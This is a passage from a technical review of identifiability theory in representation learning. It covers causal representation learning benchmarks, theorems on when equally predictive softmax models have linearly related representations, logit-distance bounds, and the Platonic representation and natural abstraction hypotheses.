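Results are better for a robot arm in a simulator. In *ROPES*, Kulkarni, Datta and colleagues (2025) tried to recover joint angles from images not labelled with those angles. For each joint, they made two datasets with different distributions of that joint's angle, as required by von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem for any number of variables. They trained a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and used its gradient to estimate how the score (the gradient of the log density) differs between them. They then trained an autoencoder to find latent variables for which each pair of datasets differs in only one coordinate.

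With one camera and three joints, MCC was at least 0.94. With two cameras and all six joints, it was 0.88 for the sixth joint but only 0.68 for the fifth, whose two datasets were harder for the classifier to tell apart. When the angles were causally related, the scores for these joints were 0.76 and 0.74.

On four of the six joints, ROPES had errors similar to those of a supervised method trained on about 13,000 labelled images. With labels for the whole dataset, the supervised method was far more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.003 for the first joint against 0.083 for ROPES. Still, ROPES did much better than the three methods did in the tunnel, and it did so on a realistic-looking scene. But lighting, background and camera position never changed, and the images came from a simulator, so the experiment does not show whether ROPES would work with real camera noise.

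A real robot might also be unable to move its joints one at a time. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, point out that theorems for general mixing functions typically rely on six assumptions at once:

- each intervention changes one variable;
- it cuts that variable off from its causes;
- interventions come in matched pairs;
- the two distributions in a pair differ sufficiently;
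- the samples are independent;
- the learner knows the number of latent variables.

Their theorem replaces the first four assumptions with conditions on the interventions as a whole. The block of all variables that any intervention changes is identifiable if nothing outside the block causes anything inside it, and if the interventions change the score in as many independent directions as the block has variables. They report that the representation kept significant information about the block in a simulated robot experiment that also violated the last two assumptions. This result is weaker than recovering each joint angle, but the experiment's conditions are closer to those of ordinary video.

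### Rendered scenes

*CausalVerse* compares methods from several families on the same rendered scenes. The table gives averages over three scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light refraction. The "sufficient change" method relies on differences between domains (here, camera views), much as nonlinear ICA relies on an auxiliary variable.

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
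| Supervised, with true latent variables | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multi-view | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the unsupervised methods kept most of the information about the latent variables but did not separate it into the right coordinates. For the contrastive and multi-view methods, this is consistent with their theory, which guarantees only that they identify blocks of variables. The scenes did not meet the conditions of the other two methods' theorems, because they had only four views and their causal graphs were not sparse. The MCC of the sufficient-change method clearly improved on a new version of the spring scene with enough views. In another test, giving this method wrong labels for the scenes reduced its R² to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average. On videos of robots and falling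 objects, five temporal methods had MCC values of only 0.17 to 0.25.

The training task also affects the results. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) varied the task in two CausalVerse settings while keeping the causal constraints fixed. Contrastive learning reached MCC values of 0.36 and 0.62, compared with 0.16 and 0.48 for a task based on clustering the representations. Even at the highest of these scores, the variables remain substantially mixed.

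Progress has been clearer on simpler images. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) used pairs of rendered objects whose related factors were Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, much like the pairs in the theorem about LeJEPA. Its method recovered most of the related factors up to a linear map and a shift, although success depended on how it estimated entropy. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports DCI scores of 0.84 on Shapes3D and 0.46 on MPI3D, two older benchmarks with known factors. FactorVAE, one of the methods in the 2019 disentanglement study, scored 0.61 and 0.24.

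### Gene-perturbation data

Perturb-seq experiments in biology provide real interventions on a large scale. Researchers disrupt chosen genes and measure the activity of many genes in each of thousands of cells. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025) calls such data an ideal testbed because they cover many experimental conditions, but notes that their high dimensionality is a challenge.

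A more basic problem is that most of the relevant theorems require an intervention on every latent variable. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) points out that real cell experiments rarely meet this requirement, and aims only to separate the factors that respond to perturbations from those that do not. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) models hidden cellular programs that change over time, and reports better predictions for perturbations absent from the training data. It suggests that the theory is still informative when real cells only approximately meet its assumptions.

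Better prediction is useful to biologists, but it is weak evidence that a model has found the true latent variables, since a model with entangled variables and a matching decoder can predict equally well. Experimenters know which gene they disrupted, but nobody has an independent measurement of the hidden programs to compare with the learned ones. With the light tunnel, researchers can compare the variables learned from its images with its known settings.

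## Why models with equal predictions have linearly related representations

Nobody knows the true latent variables for large classifiers and language models. Still, for a large family of models, two models that make the same predictions must have the same internal representation up to an invertible linear map. The proof needs no assumption about how the data arose.

### Predictions from inner products

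A model in this family computes the probability of a label y for an input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The encoder f, usually a network up to its last hidden layer, turns the input x into a vector of m numbers. The function g gives each label y an output vector of the same length. In an image classifier, the labels are classes and their output vectors come from the final weight matrix. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far and y is the next token, a word or part of a word. The family also includes BERT, which predicts hidden words in a sentence. It includes contrastive methods too, where y is the partner of x and the sum runs over the candidates.

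Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma proved the theorem in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, adapting the arguments for auxiliary variables. Choose a reference label y₀. In the log odds of y against y₀, the normalising sum cancels:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model, with functions f′ and g′, makes the same predictions, then for every label

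f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

Now pick m labels. Put the first model's differences g(y) − g(y₀) into the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's into L′. The m equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if L is invertible,

f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

The matrix A is the same for every input. The diversity condition requires the output differences to span all m dimensions, so that some choice of labels makes L invertible. It also requires the input vectors f(x) to span all m dimensions, which is possible only if A is invertible. The two models' output differences are then related by the inverse transpose of A. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that only one of the two models has to meet the condition. The encoders can have different architectures, but the models must have the same labels and the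 same dimension m.

The condition requires at least m + 1 labels. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it has more than enough labels. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 dimensions, but the ImageNet dataset has only 1,000 classes, so a ResNet-50 trained on it cannot meet the condition.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. After applying the best linear maps, they found much stronger correlations between models at the last layer than at three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer. However, the theorem does not strictly apply to these four models, because they differ in dimension and in their predictions.

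### The same predictions from a different geometry

Suppose people label images of the white square "right", "large" or "neither". Let p and r be the square's position and half-width, measured from their means in suitable units. One model has f = (p, r), with output vectors (1, 0) for "right", (0, 1) for "large" and (0, 0) for "neither". A second model replaces position with the right edge, so f′ = (p + r, r), and its output vectors are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Because (p + r) − r = p, the two models have the same inner product for every image and label.

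| Image | First model | Second model | Probabilities of "right", "large" and "neither" in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |

In the first model, image 1 is closer to image 3 (distance 1) than to image 2 (distance 1.41). In the second model, these distances are swapped. The cosine similarity of images 1 and 2 is 0 in the first model and 0.71 in the second. The first coordinate represents position in the first model and right edge in the second.

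Nearest neighbours, angles, principal components and the meaning of single coordinates can therefore differ between models with equal predictions. Because the map between their representations is linear and invertible, it preserves midpoints, parallel lines, whatever a linear readout can compute, and whether a plane can separate two groups of inputs. If one model's activations are sparse combinations of dictionary columns, the other's are too, with the same sparse code but transformed columns. Columns that are nearly perpendicular in one model may not be in the other.

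A linear map also keeps curved arrangements curved, although it may turn a circle into an ellipse. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in the middle layers of language models. Lee, Canby and colleagues warn against using theorems about the softmax to justify claims about these layers.

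### Models with unequal dimensions

If the first model's representation has a third coordinate w, and every output vector has a zero in that coordinate, then w has no effect on the predictions and can be any function of the image. This model makes the same predictions as the two-dimensional models, but no invertible linear map relates its representation to theirs.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that if we remove the parts of the input and output vectors that never contribute to the log odds, the remaining parts have the same number of dimensions in any two models with equal predictions, and invertible linear maps relate one model's remaining parts to the other's. This number of dimensions, which they call the effective complexity, is the rank of the table of log odds for every label and input, so the predictions alone determine it. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet,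 it is at most 999, so the predictions leave at least 1,049 of the last layer's 2,048 dimensions undetermined.

### Linear properties in all models or none

Researchers often find linear patterns in the representations of language models. For example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues ask whether such a pattern in one model must appear in every model that makes the same predictions.

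Their main case is relational linearity. Let s be a text and q a question appended to it, such as "Is the text written in English?" The model represents q linearly if, for every s,

f(s followed by q) = B f(s) + b

The vector for the text alone then contains the answer in a form that a linear readout can extract. If f = A f′, substitution gives

f′(s followed by q) = A⁻¹BA f′(s) + A⁻¹b

so the second model has the property too. Without the diversity condition, the argument still works if the property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions. Under that restriction, relational linearity holds in all equally predictive models or in none. The same is true of a linear probe (a linear readout trained on a fixed representation) that reproduces the model's own answer probabilities.

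The guarantee is weaker for parallel word differences. In the part of the space that affects predictions, the two steps are parallel exactly when the log odds of "easy" against "easiest" are a constant multiple of the log odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" in every context. Outside that part, the steps could point in any direction. Large distortions there would dominate the leading principal components, yet researchers see parallel steps in plots of those components. Marconato and colleagues infer that such distortions are small in practice. Either the diversity condition happens to hold, or training has some inductive bias that the theorem does not describe.

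The theorem explains why many models would share a linear property once one of them has it, but not why any of them has it. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested how often such properties occur. They trained linear probes to predict a model's answer to a question about a sentence from the middle-layer vector of the sentence alone. For questions about tense and truthfulness, the probes matched the most likely answers of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with F1 scores of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect. For the language of the sentence, the scores were 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Gemma. For subjectivity, they were 0.88 and 0.50, and the Gemma score was no better than that of a probe trained on shuffled vectors. These differences do not contradict the all-or-none result, because the two models make different predictions.

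Real language models also break the theorem's assumptions. They often have different vocabularies. No model in the family can match the true distribution exactly, because a softmax never gives a probability of zero and some strings never occur in real text. Trained models therefore agree only approximately, which the theorem does not cover.

### Recovering the true factors by classification

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) claim in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* that ordinary classification recovers the true factors up to a linear map, which is a stronger result than linear agreement between models.

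They assume that each class c has a vector v_c on the unit sphere. The latent variables of an image in that class follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the same bump on a sphere as in the theory of InfoNCE, centred on v_c and with the same concentration κ for every class. An injective function then turns z into the image. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ_c′ exp(κ v_c′·z)

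This is the softmax family again, with the true latent variables as input vectors. A classifier that minimises the cross-entropy loss predicts the true class probabilities. The theorem for two models then implies that its representation is a linear function of z, if the representation has the right dimension and the class vectors are diverse enough.

The argument works because the labels are uncertain. An image's class probabilities show where its latent variables lie relative to all the class vectors. If a classifier recognised every class with certainty, the probabilities would contain no information about variation within a class. In simulations with five latent variables and 100 classes, R² was 0.998 at κ = 10 but 0.66 at κ = 50, where the images of a class cluster tightly around its vector. With 20 latent variables at κ = 10, R² was 0.82.

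The theorem recovers the factors in which the log odds are linear. Suppose people label squares "central" or "not central", and the log odds of "central" fall linearly with p². An optimal classifier could then encode only p² and lose all information about which side of the frame the square is on.

Language is unlikely to fit this process. If tokens are the classes, the contexts before each token must cluster around a single point, with the same spread for every token. But the contexts before "the" are far more varied than those before a rare technical term, and the contexts before "bank" would probably form separate clusters for rivers and money. The proof needs only a weaker assumption, that the log odds are linear in the latent variables. However, every softmax model satisfies this assumption when its own vectors are treated as the latent variables, so the assumption is informative only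 if someone can say independently what the true factors of language are.

Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to predict only the object's category in standard disentanglement datasets, then fitted linear readouts for other factors. For horizontal position in the real photographs of MPI3D, the correlation between true and predicted values was 0.83, compared with 0.14 for a readout from the pixels. On dSprites it was 0.99, but a readout from the pixels already reached 0.92. The theorem cannot explain the dSprites result, because the dataset has three shapes, so the output differences span at most two dimensions, and a shape's category does not depend on its position.

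### Next-token prediction and human concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, propose a process designed for text. A set of discrete concepts c, such as topic or sentiment, generates both the context x and the next token y. The concepts may cause one another, and the text need not reveal them completely. Given the concepts, x and y are independent, so for every combination c,

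log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y)

Average this over c with weights p(c | y), subtract the same equation for a reference token, and invert the matrix of output differences as before. The result is

f(x) = A [log p(c | x)]_c + b − error

The brackets contain one entry for each combination of concepts, so the representation is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities an ideal reader would assign to those combinations. If two contexts differ in just one binary concept, their representations should differ along a direction specific to that concept.

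This is weaker than recovering the concepts. Twenty binary concepts have over a million combinations, while a language model's vectors have a few thousand dimensions. A therefore cannot be inverted, and many different beliefs could produce the same vector.

The assumptions are also hard to reconcile with real text. If a passage gives a telephone number and later repeats it, the next digit depends on the exact earlier wording, so the concepts would have to include the wording itself. The error vanishes only if the context and next token together almost determine every concept, but Liu and colleagues note that a speaker's intent may not be evident in the text. They also assume that the tokens used in the proof barely differ as evidence about the concepts. "Dog" and "chien" clearly violate this if language is one of the concepts. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the proof would need 4,097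 tokens that are nearly interchangeable as evidence but still have output vectors that span the space.

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in one binary concept. In several model families, the classifier for each concept aligned with that concept's difference vector and not with the others. This result only weakly supports the theorem. Liu and colleagues trained the classifiers on the same pairs they used to compute the difference vectors, so that alignment is unsurprising. The lack of alignment between different concepts is also weak evidence because, as Lee and colleagues point out, even random concepts can have nearly perpendicular vectors in high dimensions.

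### What a successful probe can show

Much of the evidence for linear representations comes from linear probes. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, object that such probes also succeed on a sufficiently wide network with random weights. With enough random nonlinear features, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth function of the input. In their simulation with two latent variables, an untrained network needed only about 100 hidden units for a nearly perfect linear readout. The paper on cross-entropy, which Klindt co-wrote, relied on such readouts in its tests.

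They suggest also predicting in the reverse direction, from the factors to the representation. A high reverse R² means that the factors account for most of the representation's variance. They applied both tests to drawings of people and animals, using the 12 coordinates that set the figures' positions.

| Vision model DINOv3 | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Random weights | 0.66 | 0.02 |

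The forward score for random weights was measured with a well-chosen probe penalty. With the penalty used for the trained model, it was 0.33. Training clearly added structure related to position, but most of the variance had other sources. Some of that variance may come from legitimate factors that the test left out, such as skin colour and the direction each figure faced. A factor encoded along a curve would also score low. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest had the best forward score and the worst reverse score.

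The objection does not affect the theorem about equal predictions, because that theorem uses no probes. But the theorem cannot guarantee a high reverse score, because that score depends on the scale of each direction. Suppose one coordinate of a representation is the square's position, with variance 1, and another is unrelated to it, with variance 9. Position explains 10% of the total variance. If we multiply the first coordinate by 9 and divide the matching entry of every output vector by 9, all predictions stay the same, but position now explains 90%. A forward probe without a penalty gives the same result for both models.

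## When predictions are close but not equal

Two separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem that equal predictions imply linearly related representations does not strictly apply to any real pair. This would matter little if nearly equal predictions implied nearly linearly related representations. Whether they do depends on how we measure the difference between predictions.

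The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over inputs:

D(p, p′) = E_x Σ_y p(y | x) log [ p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' predicted distributions is zero only if the models agree on essentially every input. Training minimises the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's, because the expected cross-entropy loss equals that divergence plus a constant. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) proves that the divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even though no linear map relates their representations.

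### Swapping two labels at almost no cost

Suppose a model labels images of the white square "right", "large", "left" or "small". It represents each image by a vector of length 1 in the plane. The four output vectors have length ρ and point at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.

A swapped model exchanges the output vectors of "left" and "small" and rotates the image representations to match. Representations of images whose most likely label is "left" rotate 90° anticlockwise, those of images whose most likely label is "small" rotate 90° clockwise, and all others stay the same.

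For an image at 140° in the original model, the most likely label is "left" and the second most likely is "large". In the swapped model, the same image is at 230°. It is still 40° from "left", but the second most likely label is now "small".

| Length ρ | "Left", both models | "Large", original | "Large", swapped | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.774 | 0.226 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 5 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.15 |
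| 100 | 0.999996 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷ | 0.0006 |

As ρ grows, the log ratio of the two probabilities of "large" grows in proportion to ρ, while the probability that multiplies it shrinks exponentially. The divergence therefore tends to zero for every image not exactly halfway between two labels. The image vectors do not depend on ρ, so the difference between them does not change.

No linear map turns the original model's image vectors into the swapped model's. The images at 0° and 130° have the same vectors in both models, and the only linear map of the plane that leaves both vectors unchanged is the identity. But the image at 140° has a different vector in each model. Two images that are 10° apart in the original model are 100° apart in the swapped one.

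The exact theorem still holds, because it requires equal log odds for unlikely labels as well as likely ones. At ρ = 100, the log odds of "large" against "left" differ by 141 between the models. This difference barely affects the divergence, which weights each label by its probability.

Nielsen and colleagues give a construction of this kind for any dimension above one, if there are more labels than dimensions. In their simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the representations never exceeded 0.001. If every training image has a single correct label, both models also approach a perfect loss, so a low loss doesn't guarantee similar representations either.

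### Retrained image classifiers

The construction shows that this effect is possible, but not that training tends to produce it. To look for it in practice, Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier with a two-dimensional representation on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Each class formed a cluster, and some clusters changed places between runs. In one run "truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". These two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

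However, the divergence between the two runs was about 1.13, so their predictions were not close. The runs show that networks can perform equally well with differently arranged representations, but they are not a natural example of the theorem. The two-dimensional representation also makes such rearrangements more damaging. With nine or more dimensions, ten output vectors can all be equally far apart, and exchanging two of them is a reflection. Language models have many more tokens than dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be equally far apart, and exchanging two of them isn't generally a reflection.

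Wider networks may be less prone to the problem. In a synthetic task, networks 16 to 256 units wide sorted points in the plane into 4 to 18 classes by direction, with 20 random seeds per width. Wider networks had more similar predictions and representations across seeds, and these similarities varied less from one pair of runs to another.

In this experiment, the researchers measured the similarity of predictions with a new distance based on the variance of differences in log probability. They proved that if this distance is ε, a corresponding measure of dissimilarity between M-dimensional representations is at most 2Mε. This bound is informative only when it is below 1, so with two dimensions ε must be below 0.25. For the CIFAR-10 pair, ε was about 1.55.

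### Closeness of logits

In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues proved a simpler guarantee that uses the logits, the inner products f(x)·g(y) from which the softmax computes probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, so they first shift the logits to average zero over the labels. The squared logit distance is then

d² = E_x ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

where u(x) lists the logits of all the labels for input x. Every label counts equally, however unlikely it is. For the image at 140° with ρ = 100, the two lists are 191 apart.

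Let G and G′ be the matrices whose rows are the two models' centred output vectors, so that their logits are u = Gf and u′ = G′f′. If the rows of G span the representation space, the pseudoinverse G⁺ recovers f from u. Applying G⁺ to u′ gives G⁺G′f′, a linear function of f′ whose distance from f is at most ‖u − u′‖ divided by the smallest singular value of G. If the logits are similar, f is therefore close to a linear function of f′, unless that singular value is small because some direction of the representation barely affects the logits.

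The theorem about canonical correlations has the same form. For m-dimensional representations,

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

where μ is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits. With m = 2 and μ = 4, for example, a squared distance of 0.4 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.95.

### The cost of starting from the divergence

The squared logit distance is always at least twice the divergence, so models with similar logits also make similar predictions. For the opposite direction, Nielsen and colleagues have to assume that both models give every label a probability of at least τ, for some τ below 1/3. Then

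d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · D

The factor 1/τ comes from rare labels. Suppose one model assigns a token a probability of one in a million and a second model doubles it. The token's logit rises by 0.69, which adds about 0.48 to the squared logit distance, but the divergence is only about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The researchers prove that, apart from the logarithm, no better dependence on τ is possible.

The bound holds for language models but is too loose to be useful in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the smallest probability cannot exceed 1/50,000. Since (log τ)² is then at least about 117, the factor is at least 4 × 117 × 50,000, or about 23 million. To guarantee a squared logit distance of at most 1, the divergence would have to be below 4 × 10⁻⁸. The factor is this small only if all tokens are equally likely, which is not the case in a useful model. If the least likely token has a probability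 of one in a billion, the factor is about 1.7 trillion.

### Distillation experiments

Distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher, usually by minimising the divergence between their predictions. Nielsen and colleagues compared this with minimising the squared logit distance. They used a synthetic dataset with seven labels, CIFAR-100 photographs, and SUB, a set of generated bird images in 33 classes. They averaged the results over five teachers with five students each.

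| Dataset | Student minimises | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Divergence | 0.999 | 0.58 |
| Synthetic | Logit distance | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | Divergence | 0.480 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit distance | 0.493 | 0.763 |
| SUB | Divergence | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| SUB | Logit distance | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Both kinds of student labelled images about equally well, but those trained on logits had representations much closer to the teacher's. A variant that used absolute instead of squared differences gave similar correlations.

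The bird images also vary in attributes such as the colour of the crest. The researchers trained the teachers so that a linear readout could identify which of 33 attribute values an image had, and its accuracy was 0.92. For students trained on the divergence, the accuracy was 0.06, barely above the chance level of 0.03. For students trained on squared logit differences, it was 0.72, although they learned only from the teacher's outputs for the bird classes. The 33 class logits can carry this information because they can determine the teacher's ten-dimensional representation up to a linear map. A further theorem uses the squared logit distance to bound how much a concept's linear readability can degrade, which gives an approximate version of the earlier all-or-none result for linear properties.

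On the synthetic and bird datasets, the students trained on logits also ended up with a *smaller* divergence from the teacher than those trained to minimise it. Some of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from the divergence being harder to optimise, rather than from differences the divergence fails to detect. Matching every logit can also have a drawback, since a teacher's logits for unlikely labels may be mostly noise. The experiments so far do not include language models.

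### Inner layers

All these results concern the last layer, whose vectors enter the softmax linearly. Nelson and colleagues prove a result for earlier layers. They split a network into an encoder f, which ends at the layer of interest, and the later layers g. They assume that any two optimal training runs have the same outputs, that g is smooth and injective, and that g stretches or shrinks small steps by a factor of at most 1 + L. The proof has three steps:

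1. Since g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)), the map T = g′⁻¹ ∘ g turns one run's representation into the other's.
2. T stretches small steps by a factor of at most (1 + L)². If the representations fill convex regions, the same limit applies to long distances, so T changes no distance by more than (2L + L²)Δ, where Δ is the diameter of the representation.
3. By a theorem in geometry, some rigid motion (a rotation or reflection plus a shift) then comes within c√(2L + L²)Δ of T at every point.

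"Near" here allows for distortion by the later layers, but both runs must still reach the training optimum. An autoencoder can do this without reconstructing its inputs perfectly. With squared error, its best possible output is the average of the images consistent with its input, and every optimal run produces that same average.

The convexity assumption rules out rearranged clusters like those in the CIFAR-10 runs. Without it, a representation could consist of separate clusters, and T could move each one rigidly to a new place without changing the distances between nearby points.

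The bound has the same form as the earlier one for autoencoders, and in three dimensions c is about 18.8. With L = 0.01, the bound on the error is 2.7 times the diameter of the whole representation, so it is uninformative. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the diameter would require L to be about 0.000014. The theorem identifies a property that should make inner layers agree, but its guarantee is far too weak to be useful for ordinary networks.

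Language models pose a further difficulty because equal predictions determine their last layer only up to a linear map, which can itself stretch distances. Nelson and colleagues apply the theorem to these models without including that stretch in the bound. One could instead extend g to output the centred logits, which equal predictions determine exactly, but the output vectors would then have to preserve distances too.

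An experiment tested the predicted trend by training pairs of small autoencoders on the MNIST handwritten digits, with layers designed to limit how much the decoders stretched distances. Pairs with less stretching had representations that agreed better after a rotation, even though they reconstructed the digits less well. At the extreme, the networks were linear, so agreement up to a rotation is unsurprising.

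### Using ICA to fix the rotation

A second theorem by Nelson and colleagues concerns representations that already agree up to a linear map with error ε. Whitening each representation and then applying linear ICA makes them agree up to order and sign, with an error of at most Kε + K′ε². Their method for disentangling autoencoders uses the same steps, but here the aim is only to make two runs agree, so the coordinates do not have to be independent or correspond to true factors.

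The ICA objective must still have a clear peak at one set of axes. The constants K and K′ grow when some direction of the representation has very little variance, and as the peak becomes flatter. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for Gaussian representations, for which the objective has no peak.

### Comparisons of separately trained models

Nelson and colleagues then compared pairs of existing models: two runs of the language model Pythia-160M, two runs of the image classifier ResNet-18, and two pairs of masked autoencoders, which fill in hidden parts of images. The models in one autoencoder pair differed in size. The table gives the average distance between matched vectors as a fraction of the largest distance between any two vectors in the representation. The rotation also includes an overall change of scale.

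| Pair | Reordering and signs only | Best rotation | Best linear map | ICA on each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair A | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair B | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Finding the best rotation or linear map requires both models' vectors for the same inputs. ICA processes each model separately, and only the final matching of coordinates uses both. ICA achieved between 25% (Pythia) and 59% (pair A) of the improvement that the best rotation gave over reordering alone.

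The pattern does not fit the two theories closely. The Pythia comparison used the layer just before the output, where theory predicts agreement up to a linear map, but a general linear map was only slightly better than a rotation. For the masked autoencoders, theory predicts agreement up to a rotation if the decoder hardly stretches distances. A linear map removed more than half of the error that the rotation left, so the decoders probably stretch some directions much more than others. The Pythia result is not evidence about the inner layers of language models, because it comes from the layer just before the output.

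Two details make the absolute numbers hard to interpret. The researchers measured the errors on the same data they used to fit the maps, which favours the linear map because it has the most free parameters. They also give no baseline, such as the error from always guessing the average vector. If the vectors lay on a sphere around their average, that error would be at least 0.5, and 0.131 would be fairly good. But a few outliers could increase the largest distance and make every error look small.

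### What one can infer from similar predictions

If two models have similar logits, their last-layer representations are linearly related. Similar loss or accuracy does not justify this conclusion, and for models with large vocabularies, a small divergence between their predictions does not guarantee it either. Anyone with access to both models could compare their logits, but they could just as easily fit a linear map between the representations directly. The bound is more useful as an explanation, because it shows that the representation depends on how a model ranks and spaces all the labels, including those it would almost never predict.

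Uncertainty in the data may make the counterexample less likely in practice. With ρ = 10, the image at 140° was ambiguous between "left" and "large", and the swap produced a divergence of 3.2. In text, several next words are often plausible, and a word that is implausible in one context is plausible in another. A model that misplaces the plausible words relative to one another predicts worse in each such context. Text should therefore restrict language models more than single-label photographs restrict classifiers, although no theorem yet gives a useful bound based on this idea.

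When retrained networks agree more closely than the theorems guarantee, training or architecture must be part of the explanation. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the early phase of training may contribute, and the experiments with wider networks suggest that network size matters. Identifiability theory cannot explain the extra agreement because it does not distinguish between solutions with the same loss.

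## The argument from identifiability to shared abstractions

Two hypotheses predict that different learners will form the same abstractions. One of them, the natural abstraction hypothesis, was proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. It holds roughly that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will use approximately the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites several observations as evidence for it. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the likely meanings before hearing it. Neural networks seem to contain concepts that people recognise, and engineers can often merge separately trained networks.

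The Platonic representation hypothesis is only about neural networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They suggest that this happens because fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, larger networks can get closer to the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. Their hypothesis concerns how a representation arranges all inputs, whereas Wentworth's concerns individual concepts.

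### Measuring similarity between networks

Huh and colleagues compare models by which inputs they place close together. They find each input's k nearest neighbours in both representations and score the models by the average share of neighbours in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also agreed more with one another. To compare vision with language, they gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models. More capable language models agreed better with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average (k = 10). Unrelated models would score about 0.01 on the 1,024 pairs, so the agreement is not due to chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

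Other scores compare representations as a whole. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, uses the inner products between all pairs of inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can score higher on such measures without being more alike. One reason is width. If two unrelated Gaussian representations have as many dimensions as there are inputs, chance correlations alone give a linear CKA of about 0.5. The other is depth. Researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. The correction is to shuffle which caption belongs to which image, repeat the whole analysis many times, and count only the similarity that exceeds nearly all the shuffled results.

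Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of local and global similarity changed both the scale of the structure and the kind of property compared. Scale alone may therefore not explain the contrast.

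These scores are also a poor test of linear identifiability. Models with equal predictions can have different nearest neighbours, so the score can be low even when their representations are perfectly linearly related. Fitting a linear map to 1,024 pairs would also be a poor test, because a representation with more than 1,024 dimensions can generally be mapped exactly onto any other on that many inputs.

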